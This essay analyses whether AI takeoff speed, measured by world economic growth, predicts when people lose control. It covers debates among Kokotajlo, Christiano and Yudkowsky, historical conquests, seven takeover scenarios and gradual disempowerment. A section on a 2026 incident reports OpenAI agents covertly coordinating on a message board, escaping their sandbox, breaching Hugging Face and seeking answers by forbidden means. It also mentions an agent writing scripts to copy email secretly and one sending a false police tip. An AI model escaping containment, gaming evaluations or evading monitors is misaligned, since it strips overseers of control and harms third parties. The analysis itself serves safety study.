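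Suppose a company could run enough AI to do the work of 10 million skilled people. Spread across the economy, that AI would add less than 0.3% to the world's workforce of more than 3.5 billion. If the company put it all into AI research instead, and the field employed 300,000 people, the AI workers would outnumber the human ones by about 33 to 1. The work wouldn't go 33 times as fast, because the researchers would have to share the computing power available for experiments. But AI progress could still speed up a great deal before anybody noticed a change in gross world product.

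The political lag is longer on some routes than on others. Governments and companies would have to adopt AI widely before they came to depend on it, and wide adoption also raises output. If people lose their influence through that dependence, the political and economic lags may be about the same length.

### The evidence from earlier technologies

Economists have studied the economic lag for general-purpose technologies, which are technologies that many industries can use, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Matthew Barnett quoted a summary of this research from *The Economics of Growth*, a textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. According to the textbook, such technologies raise output in the long run, but businesses first have to go through costly restructuring. At first, a good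 new technology can even reduce output, productivity and employment.

Electricity in factories is the classic case. An owner who replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor gained fairly little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory around the flow of work, which often had to wait for a new building.

Kokotajlo called Barnett's comment an excellent point and linked to a 2017 paper in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson asked why productivity was growing so slowly when AI seemed to be advancing so quickly. They considered whether the hopes for AI were false, the statistics missed the gains or a few firms were keeping them, but thought the most important reason was probably delay. Companies have to install enough of the new technology for it to matter, retrain staff and reorganise how they work.

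How long companies take to adopt AI affects how fast the economy grows as well as when the growth starts. Suppose AI eventually doubles the output of a third of the economy and leaves the rest unchanged. Total output is then a third higher than it would otherwise be. If this happens over five years, annual world growth rises by about 6 percentage points, from 3% to roughly 9%. If it takes twenty years, growth rises by about 1.4 points, to only about 4.5%. The technology is the same, but growth accelerates by Kokotajlo's standard only in the first case.

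If AI is like earlier technologies, this research gives good reason to expect a long lag before it affects the economy. It provides much less evidence about the lag before AI affects politics. Ministries and armies also have to reorganise, and they are not known to do so faster than companies. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for uses of AI that need hardly any reorganisation, such as a leader starting to take a system's advice.

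AI might also differ from electricity by doing some of the restructuring itself. A capable AI system might write the new software, train the staff and plan the new building.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on deployment

Christiano gave Kokotajlo a related reply when they discussed the post. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than past products. Companies could then use a new system to speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one.

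Suppose developers release a much better generation of AI every year. If each generation takes five years to spread through the economy, the sixth appears just as the first reaches its full effect on GWP. By then, any of the later generations could have caused people to lose their influence. But if a generation spreads in six months, its effect on output is visible before the next one appears, so people get a warning while the systems in use are still relatively weak.

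Christiano's reply implies a shorter economic lag in the earlier example. If companies need one year instead of five to put AI to use, growth accelerates in year 5 on average, while people still lose their influence in year 7. The chance that influence is lost first then falls from 68% to 32% if the two dates are independent, and from 85% to 15% if their correlation is 0.8. AI's abilities arrive when they did before, so a disagreement about how fast companies can use AI is enough to reverse the forecast.

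Christiano accepted that businesses are slow to adopt current AI. He thought they would adopt powerful AI quickly, and the systems in between at an intermediate speed. Kokotajlo found this reply helpful but didn't significantly change his position.

The reply is more convincing for software than for things that have to be physically built. A company can update an accounting program everywhere overnight. But when Yudkowsky asked which parts of the economy AI could improve without running into regulation, Christiano's list included factories, solar panels, mining equipment and power lines, which AI may design quickly but someone still has to build.

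Yudkowsky thought governments would hold back output more than anything else would. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. He pointed out that governments also restrict housebuilding and migration, both of which could raise output a great deal without AI. He imagined a company whose technology was good enough both to end the world and to drive a car properly, with the world ending a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

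Kokotajlo later added to his post Yudkowsky's suggestion that red tape could keep AI from transforming the economy until some system was powerful enough to get around it. A system that can get around governments may well be able to end people's influence too. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody died. Christiano thought it very likely that the world would see a year of 10% growth first, although he admitted that this might come too late to help.

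On regulation, Christiano answered that some places might refuse to build things, but the whole world was unlikely to. The effect on world growth, though, depends on how large the willing countries are. Suppose the rest of the world keeps growing at 3%. A country that produces a fifth of world output would have to grow by 33% in a year to bring world growth to 9%. A group of countries with two-fifths of world output would have to grow by 18%. Even very fast growth in one small country with relaxed rules would hardly show up in GWP.

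Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for medicines, cars and houses, which most large economies regulate heavily. It is weaker for computers and data-centre equipment, where companies can often expand quickly. Existing rules seldom stop an AI company from using its own system for research, or a politician from asking an AI for advice, so they delay growth more than they delay the loss of influence. A government could delay the loss of influence too by licensing the training and internal use of powerful AI.

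### World growth in 2026

World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund's latest forecasts, from October 2026, are for growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). All three figures are close to the usual rate and far below 9%.

An old argument holds that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implies nearly the same chance of 8% economic growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was below 4%, so anyone who still accepts the argument should now think transformative AI by 2032 is much less likely than they did before. Kokotajlo never accepted it, so the growth figure gives him little reason to change his mind.

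AI already contributes to growth, but the contribution the IMF describes so far comes mainly from spending on AI. The Straits Times reported that investment in AI infrastructure was helping to offset an energy shock from the war in the Middle East, and was largely responsible for a small improvement in the forecast. Building a data centre adds to output through spending on construction and chips, before the AI inside has done any useful work. The faster growth that Christiano expects would come mostly from AI making people and machines more productive. The IMF said it "remains to be seen" whether the spending will lead to faster productivity growth, as quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

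A small productivity gain would also be hard to distinguish from other changes in the economy. An IMF official said world growth in 2026 would have fallen to 2.5% if countries and companies hadn't drawn down their oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand. That is 0.6 points below the forecast. In the example where AI takes twenty years to double the output of a third of the economy, it adds about 1.4 points a year to growth, and a bad energy shock could hide a large part of that gain.

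World totals can also hide what is happening in particular countries. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) describes a widening economic divide. Business Standard reports that the comparable number of countries was 54 six months earlier. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware. Kokotajlo agreed with Christiano that growth in the most technologically advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because it should accelerate there first. But the IMF forecasts growth of only 2.3% for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, partly because so much US spending on AI goes to imports.

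Christiano and Kokotajlo can both accept all of these figures. If Christiano is right, ordinary growth is good news, because people should see it accelerate before they lose their influence. If Kokotajlo is right, we can infer very little from ordinary growth about how much time is left. An AI-driven boom with people still clearly in charge would be strong evidence for Christiano. The corresponding evidence for Kokotajlo would be people losing their influence while growth was still 3%, and by then it would be too late for them to do much about it.

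A measure with a shorter lag would help. Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that the share prices of AI companies would be significantly better than world output, though still not great. Investors pay today for profits they expect years from now, so share prices can rise long before companies finish adopting the technology. But prices can also fall because investors expect less profit, even if the technology is as capable as ever. The IMF's chief economist named a reassessment of AI profitability as one of the risks to growth. An AI system could also be very good at shutting people out of decisions without being a good product.

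### The European conquests as a precedent

Kokotajlo chose the European conquests as a historical example of people losing their influence before growth accelerated. By 1700, he wrote, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and he dated the real take-off in gross world product (GWP) growth to around 1850. In his reading, non-Western peoples had passed something like a point of no return by 1700, when GWP still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity.

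Kokotajlo's example of how fast this can go is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers. The Aztec capital fell in 1521. Two years is less time than many superior products take to win a market. Kokotajlo also concluded that a conqueror can start small and build up, and so doesn't need an overwhelming technological lead. He admitted that wars often take longer, but said that such variation supported his overall argument. It does support his claim that growth is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that conquest usually comes before growth accelerates.

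Cortés also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac. European diseases later devastated peoples throughout the Americas. Without these diseases, the conquest might have taken much longer or failed, so it is a poor guide to what a modest lead in technology can achieve on its own.

The disease objection has less force in Asia, where people had lived with most of the same diseases as Europeans. The Portuguese still captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and used their ships and forts to control important trade routes. But they did not conquer the large empires inland. Europeans gained much less territory from their lead in ships and guns where disease did not help them.

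Christiano objected that growth had already picked up by 1700. He used population figures for Britain and Spain from the Maddison Project, a collection of long-run economic statistics, along with rougher estimates for the world. Population is a fair stand-in for output for most of history because living standards changed slowly.

| Period | Britain, growth per year | Spain, growth per year | World, growth per year |
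|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

These rates were high for the time, though they look tiny today. Christiano pointed out that at 0.14% a year, a population would grow about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. The usual rough estimates for world population growth over that period are closer to 50-fold. Britain had therefore been growing unusually fast for centuries before 1700, and its growth rate more than doubled after 1500.

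Spain fits Kokotajlo's story better. It conquered Mexico and Peru in the early sixteenth century, yet its population grew only slightly faster over the next two centuries than over the previous five. Evidently, a country could win an empire without much faster growth at home.

Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output instead of population. In these estimates, growth was uneven for centuries, and an observer could not confidently have said until 1700 that the world was moving to a faster kind of growth. He argued that the point of no return had already passed by then. He dismissed a burst of growth around 1350 as a recovery from earlier disasters. Christiano answered that anyone worried about such bursts should look at a period long enough to include both the disasters and the recovery. Growth between 1000 and 1500 was still high by the standards of earlier history.

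Kokotajlo's own output figures imply average growth of about 0.10% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.27% from 1500 to 1700, or 2.6 times as much. His modern threshold for acceleration is 9%, three times the usual 3%. By a similar ratio, growth came close to accelerating during the two centuries when Europeans made most of these conquests. It looks flat on his graph because the later rise was so much larger.

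Christiano put the history in modern terms. Suppose American output doubles in 15 years and then doubles again in seven. An observer could be sure that growth had changed only at the end of the seven-year doubling, but the world would have become clearly strange during it. Christiano wouldn't find this surprising, and he wondered whether he and Kokotajlo really disagreed. Kokotajlo thought the scenario plausible, but he also gave weight to faster ones and to ones with a longer gap between the loss of influence and the change in growth. He said the exchange had made him think that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence for such a gap than he had supposed.

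The conquests also don't fit his picture of a technology that leads separately to lost influence and to faster growth, because some of the later growth was a result of conquest. Europeans brought back silver, opened new trade routes and planted American crops such as potatoes and maize, which fed larger populations in Europe and Asia. The deaths of so many people in the Americas reduced world output, so the world total partly hid both the growth in Europe and the losses in the Americas.

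Kokotajlo said that nobody should rely heavily on such an analogy, and that he wasn't sure what the historical equivalent of an alignment failure would be. Other conquests could have given a different pattern. The Mongols conquered much of Asia and part of Europe in the thirteenth century, and world output fell by about 14% between 1200 and 1300, according to the estimates he used. Millions of people lost control of their futures, and there was no economic boom before the conquests or soon after.

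The year 1700 is also too precise a date to apply to everyone outside Europe. The Aztec rulers had lost nearly everything by 1521. In 1700, Indigenous nations still held most of the North American interior, the Mughal Empire was close to its greatest extent, and China's Qing rulers were not under any European power's control. Japan allowed the Dutch to trade only from a small island at Nagasaki, and in the late nineteenth century it industrialised under its own government. Europeans did come to dominate much of the world, but we know that in hindsight, and a Mughal official in 1700 would have had good reason to think that his empire still had plenty of choices.

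## How takeoff speed and irreversibility come apart

Kokotajlo also objected to using economic growth to define takeoff speed. People hope for a slow takeoff mainly because they expect it to give them time to notice failures, argue about them and prepare. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* he proposed defining it by those benefits directly. By his definition, a takeoff is slower the more these five conditions hold in the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major point of no return that AI could cause:

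1. There are warning shots, smaller failures of alignment that people can survive and learn from.
2. The important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being adjusted copies of one model.
3. Many more people worry about AI risk, and they worry about it much more.
4. Many projects are making progress in AI, not just a few.
5. The world is already changing quickly and strangely.

None of these conditions is a measure of speed. Kokotajlo admitted that the definition was imprecise, but he thought it better to start from what people care about and make it precise later. He also wanted people to ask whether some of the conditions might hold without the others. For example, a dozen companies could build powerful AI without any of them having an instructive accident. Strengthening a condition isn't always safer, either. With many leading projects, one AI is less likely to outrun everybody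 else, but the developers will find it harder to agree on a limit.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo described one takeoff that is slow by the five conditions but fast by Christiano's growth test. Companies invent robots, self-driving cars and other profitable AI products, then need years to install them around the world. Meanwhile, people see weaker systems fail and research accelerate. By the time somebody builds a powerful AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, everyone is alarmed. It still neutralises its opponents quickly, so the point of no return passes while the world economy is growing at 3% a year. AI research then speeds up so much that growth jumps straight to 300% a year, so output quadruples within a year. Output grew by less than 13% over the previous four years, but it would have had to double for the takeoff to be slow by Christiano's test.

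In the opposite scenario, a government joins forces with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs and get a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opponents, perhaps by persuading the government that a few restrictions will keep it safe. A 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million, so the AI replaces few workers until the price falls, and the restrictions also hold it back. World output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, although a single project takes people past the point of no return in a short time.

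The scenario with the alarmed public has a weakness, because widespread concern should delay the point of no return or prevent it. Kokotajlo thought an unaligned AI could neutralise its opponents quickly because in 2020 they were a "tiny group of researchers and weirdos". If everyone is alarmed, its opponents include governments and much of the public, and it would need more time or far more political skill to neutralise them. The expensive government AI has an easier task, because it only has to convince the officials who already own it.

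Kokotajlo expected the five conditions to be correlated with the growth test, though probably not very strongly.

### Seven takeover scenarios

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven better-known takeover scenarios in 2021. Christiano had described two of them in *What failure looks like* (2019), and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had described two more in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

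| Scenario | Sudden jump in capability? | What makes it irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and nobody can stop it |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Yes, over several months | Several AIs run whole industries, and within two years people depend on them and can't get past their defences |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (Christiano) | No | No single event; human goals gradually lose influence to those of AI systems |
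| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | No | AIs can seize the sensors and reports by which people judge them |
| Production Web (Critch) | No | Automated companies become too well defended and too necessary to shut down |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (Christiano) | No | A war, disaster or cyberattack sets off failures from which people can't recover |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | No | One AI pulls so far ahead that it can defeat everyone else |

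Five of the seven scenarios involve no sudden jump, yet people lose control differently in each. Researchers took the slow scenarios seriously. In a survey aimed at leading people in AI safety and governance, respondents estimated the likelihood of different scenarios, assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average they put 16% on some version of the brain in a box, 18% on part 1 of Christiano's essay and 16% on part 2. War and misuse together got 26%, and other causes 25%.

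Part 1 starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can train an AI to reduce reported crime, and actual crime may also fall for a while. Eventually the AI reduces reported crime further by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People correct such problems until the corrections become too complicated for them, and then they hand the corrections to AI as well, with another measurable goal. Christiano expected people to get richer for a while, so experts would have good reasons to disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that stopped using AI would fall behind.

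This is a form of gradual disempowerment, the loss of influence as AI replaces people step by step. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to employees. Once people have delegated their work to 100 billion of them, more than ten for every human, people have no other way to get it done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to take the work back. No single employee makes the loss irreversible, so, as with any slow loss, its date would depend heavily on the threshold a forecaster chose.

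Critch's Production Web begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that let it run everything outcompete those that don't, and before long the automated companies trade mostly with one another. Regulators lose track of them. Because their goods are cheap and plentiful, courts that judge monopolies by harm to consumers don't object. By the time everyone agrees the companies are dangerous, people can't stop them. In one version, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

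Critch told the story with managers automated first, then with engineers automated first, and he also varied how the banks respond. The ending stayed the same. He concluded that competitive pressure drove the process, so aligning or closing one company might not be enough, and that such processes could arise at any speed of AI progress. Because he wrote the endings himself, the variations illustrate these conclusions but don't prove them.

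In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Developers may not notice, because performing well in training helps such systems gain influence. The systems behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal. Then a crisis makes a few automated systems fail, which disrupts others, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. Christiano expected the unrecoverable catastrophe to come in a period like this. But the crisis is the point of no return only if people could still have reduced their dependence on AI until the week before. If they had already been unable to do so for five years, they lost their influence five years earlier and the crisis only exposed the loss.

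Clarke and Martin's comparison also shows that the point of no return can move even if the speed of progress stays the same. An AI whose goal is to make every police statistic and opinion poll look good can't turn on people until it can fool them or take over the sensors. The Production Web's companies aim only to produce more, so they can act against human interests as soon as nobody can stop them. That requires less capability, so the point of no return comes earlier. Clarke and Martin expected it to come earlier still in part 2 of Christiano's essay, because influence-seeking systems don't have to keep anything looking good once they can keep control.

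One objection is that cruder goals should also produce worse accidents while people can still respond. Clarke and Martin agreed, and said competition would have to be stronger in the Production Web to explain why people carried on.

### Competition in place of speed

If an AI becomes superintelligent in a week, it is easy to explain why nobody stopped it. A scenario in which the danger builds up over ten years needs an explanation of why companies kept deploying the systems and governments let them. Slow scenarios therefore assume strong competitive pressure and a poor response instead of very fast progress.

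Whether those assumptions are plausible depends partly on which earlier danger AI resembles. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that an unprecedented harm should attract unprecedented support for preventing it. The restraint of nuclear powers since 1945 is some evidence for his view. Joe Carlsmith, the author of a long report on power-seeking AI, pointed to climate change instead. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse decades later. AI will probably be more like climate change if its harms come late and fall mostly on people who didn't cause them, and more like nuclear weapons if the harms come quickly and also hit those who caused them.

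Clarke and Martin also thought the danger is greatest when small fixes correct misbehaviour in weaker AI systems but not in stronger ones. Each success gives people confidence to hand over more decisions, and the fixes fail later on systems that are much harder to control. If small fixes always worked, there would be no catastrophe, and if they never worked, a series of accidents might frighten people into stopping. Christiano similarly worried that developers who are good at preventing small failures may never have a medium-sized one as a warning.

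### Separable but correlated

Takeoff speed and the point of no return are therefore separate things, but it would be wrong to call them independent. Suppose that AI capability could be measured on a single scale, and that a clear warning comes at level 40. The time left after the warning is

time left = (level at the point of no return − 40) / progress per year.

People avoid the point of no return if they can respond within that time. The numbers below are invented.

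| Progress per year | Level at the point of no return | Time left | Time needed to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 4 years | 2 years | In time |
| 60 | 100 | 1 year | 2 years | Too late |
| 15 | 64 | 1.6 years | 2 years | Too late |
| 15 | 100 | 4 years | 5 years | Too late |

Only the second row has faster progress. In the third, the systems have cruder goals and need less capability to escape control. In the fourth, competition delays the response, so people act too late despite having four years. Speed still matters because, with everything else unchanged, progress at four times the rate leaves a quarter of the time. Christiano similarly called a fast takeoff a possible key risk factor but said he was scared even if people had several years.

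The benefit of a slower takeoff depends on what people would do with the extra time. It helps a lot with a single AI in a laboratory, since researchers could study and correct it before it got too strong. It helps less where companies are pushing one another to automate, because they would also have longer to become dependent on AI. Takeoff speed also doesn't determine the date when people lose their influence. They could lose it through a slow process that ended in 2030, well before a sudden jump in AI capability in 2045.

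### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI called a July 2026 attack by its own AI agents a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), begins in May, when OpenAI was training research models it didn't plan to release. For many tasks, it had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. They could still reach an internal service for installing software, and on 12 May one agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents turned the service into a message board and found a way through it to the internet.

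An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its security tests. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

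They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Some of the agents looked for answers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and found that 1,206 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*.

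Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

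Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. The objection has some merit, because OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software and had switched off protections that its customers' systems have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make such attacks over 100 times less likely. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

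But a warning shot for alignment doesn't require malice. One agent reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems, then attacked them after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI also found that, during training, it had rewarded some agents for getting results by forbidden means. The agents weren't doing what their developers intended, partly because of how OpenAI had trained them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the episode a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI did lose control of some of its computers, but it got them back. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone permanently lost the ability to restrain AI, so the episode was not a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense.

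### What people learned

OpenAI learned that its existing tools could have caught the attack. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't used it on these tests. The latest version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring in training and testing whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

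These are sensible changes, and the rule about pausing corrects the mistake of 27 June. But they could also be the kind of fix that Clarke and Martin worried about, one that works on today's models and makes people too confident about the next ones. Fixes can also have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

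Other companies had similar incidents. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several:

- Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations from a badly configured test.
- In May, Google's Gemini did the same to three companies, partly by guessing passwords.
- In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.
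- In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

Meta has also reported intrusions by its models, but Axios notes that Meta and Anthropic disclosed theirs only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A failure can warn people only if they hear about it. Some of Claude's intrusions happened before the attack, and OpenAI might have taken more care in June if it had known about them.

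American government agencies have since tried to spread the lessons. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The practices are voluntary, so a company can still keep quiet about a failure unless another rule requires it to report.

### The other conditions in 2026

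Nobody can know yet whether 2026 is in the crucial period, because that depends on when the first potential point of no return comes. If 2026 is in that period, the condition about warning shots clearly holds.

Several companies are building leading models, so progress is fairly widely spread. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. But these systems may not differ in ways that matter for safety. Models from at least four companies broke into real systems during testing, which suggests that separate developers can produce the same fault. Still, instances of similar models don't always fail together. About 700 agents at OpenAI did so in the attack, but others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

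Concern about AI has grown a great deal since 2020. After OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, members of Congress responded with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass would come too late for that danger. Concern also doesn't give outsiders control, since the companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them, as Csernatoni (2026)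 argues in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*.

The evidence that the world has become strange is mixed. About 1,200 AI agents secretly organising themselves on a message board would have seemed like science fiction in 2020. In November 2026, after failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be to blame. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and found no evidence of malicious AI. People are starting to suspect AI when ordinary computer systems fail, but most of the economy still works much as it did.

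World output shows almost none of this. In 2021 Kokotajlo worked out that, on Christiano's view, if human-level AI arrived in 2030, the economy would double over the four years from 2025 through 2028 and then double again in 2029 alone. The IMF reports or forecasts ordinary growth for 2025 through 2027, so output would have to grow by about 81% in 2028 to complete the first doubling on time. If human-level AI does arrive by 2030, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by Christiano's test, even though people had the warning shots and much of the public concern that Kokotajlo associated with a slow one.

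## Losing influence through dependence on AI

Kokotajlo gives an example in which narrow AI products are too profitable for politicians to restrain. People lose their chance to prevent a catastrophe, even with no sudden jump in capability and no power-seeking AI system. He adds in *The date of AI Takeover* that, in this scenario, AI would become more capable much faster than researchers learned to make it safe. People worried about AI risk would wish they had built a political movement earlier, when fewer people opposed them.

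Suppose a government considers a limit on AI while the industry is small, and a few companies object. Ten years later, pension funds own shares in those companies, hospitals run on their software, several towns depend on data centres for income, and the finance ministry relies on the tax revenue. The same limit would now hurt far more people, most of whom mean no harm.

The government could still impose the limit. Showing that people in general could lose their influence through dependence requires explaining why governments and companies would stop answering to them.

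### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, offers such an explanation. It assumes that AI improves step by step and that no AI system plans to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that all of them need people to do the work. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which limits how badly it can treat them. People hardly notice the influence they have from being needed, because no society has ever been without it.

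People could lose influence as AI takes over their work. It would replace employees first and later the managers who decide what to build and whom to pay. A company that kept people in those jobs would have higher costs and make decisions more slowly than its rivals. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make people less competitive even before the AI was ready. Critch's Production Web scenario ends with a similar loss of human influence.

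The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out. For example, a sect that forbade farming would starve. If machines grow the food, write the books and keep people company, beliefs that harm people can spread without that check. AI systems would also produce most of what people read and watch, and learn what holds their attention.

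The state needs people for money, administration and force. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies, drafts its laws with AI and polices its streets with AI would no longer need its citizens for these. It may still hold elections, but officials would have fewer reasons to care about voters and might come to see human decisions as slow or as a security risk.

People can normally use one of these systems to correct another. For example, voters can elect a government that taxes companies that cut wages, and newspapers can expose a government that lies. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken these corrections at the same time. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws would bring them more profit. A state with better tools for shaping opinion could more easily stop citizens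 from organising against it or the companies.

A correction can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by paying everybody an income from a tax on AI. People can eat, but they now depend on the government for their living, and they have lost the jobs that gave them leverage over it.

According to the paper, aligning each AI system with its user or developer wouldn't be enough to keep people from losing influence. Every company's AI could do exactly what the company wants while the companies together displace people. Individual decisions to rely on AI can be sensible even if nobody would have chosen their combined result.

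### From wages to political bargaining power

The chain from wages to taxes to political power is the easiest part of the argument to check. In a hypothetical example, a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 20%. AI then doubles total output but cuts wages by two-thirds.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
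| Income from capital | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government's revenue has risen from 26 to 42, while workers' after-tax income has fallen from 42 to 14. The government could make up the whole loss of 28 by spending the extra revenue of 16 and raising the tax on capital to just under 27%, which is lower than the rate workers pay.

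Whether the government would do it depends on who can force it to. Before AI, if all workers had refused to pay their taxes, the government would have lost more than two-thirds of its income. With AI, it would lose only 14%, and the remaining 36 would be more than it used to collect from everybody. A general strike would also put much less pressure on the government, since most output would no longer need workers. The owners of the AI would gain the leverage that workers lost, because they could threaten to move their data centres abroad and deprive the government of most of its budget.

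Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, countries whose governments are funded by oil or other resources instead of by taxing their citizens. Citizens of several Gulf monarchies, for example, have high incomes but little political influence. But political scientists disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian.

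Norway is a counterexample. It was a well-established democracy when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969, and it still is one. The institutions people built while the state needed their taxes survived when it needed those taxes less. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight, so neither its history nor any other country's shows what happens when a state can do without people altogether.

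Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly all of the paper but doesn't think the link between taxation and representation matters much. He puts more weight on what people can do if a government ignores them, such as strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. This seems right, because governments have often given votes and benefits to people who paid little tax, but have seldom been able to ignore everyone who did the work and the fighting.

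Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism and some historical comparisons, but they don't measure how much influence people have lost so far, or how fast falling wages would lead to a loss of political power.

### Where the loss becomes irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues say the final disempowerment would be global and permanent, but they leave open where the threshold lies. Going through the chain one step at a time narrows it down.

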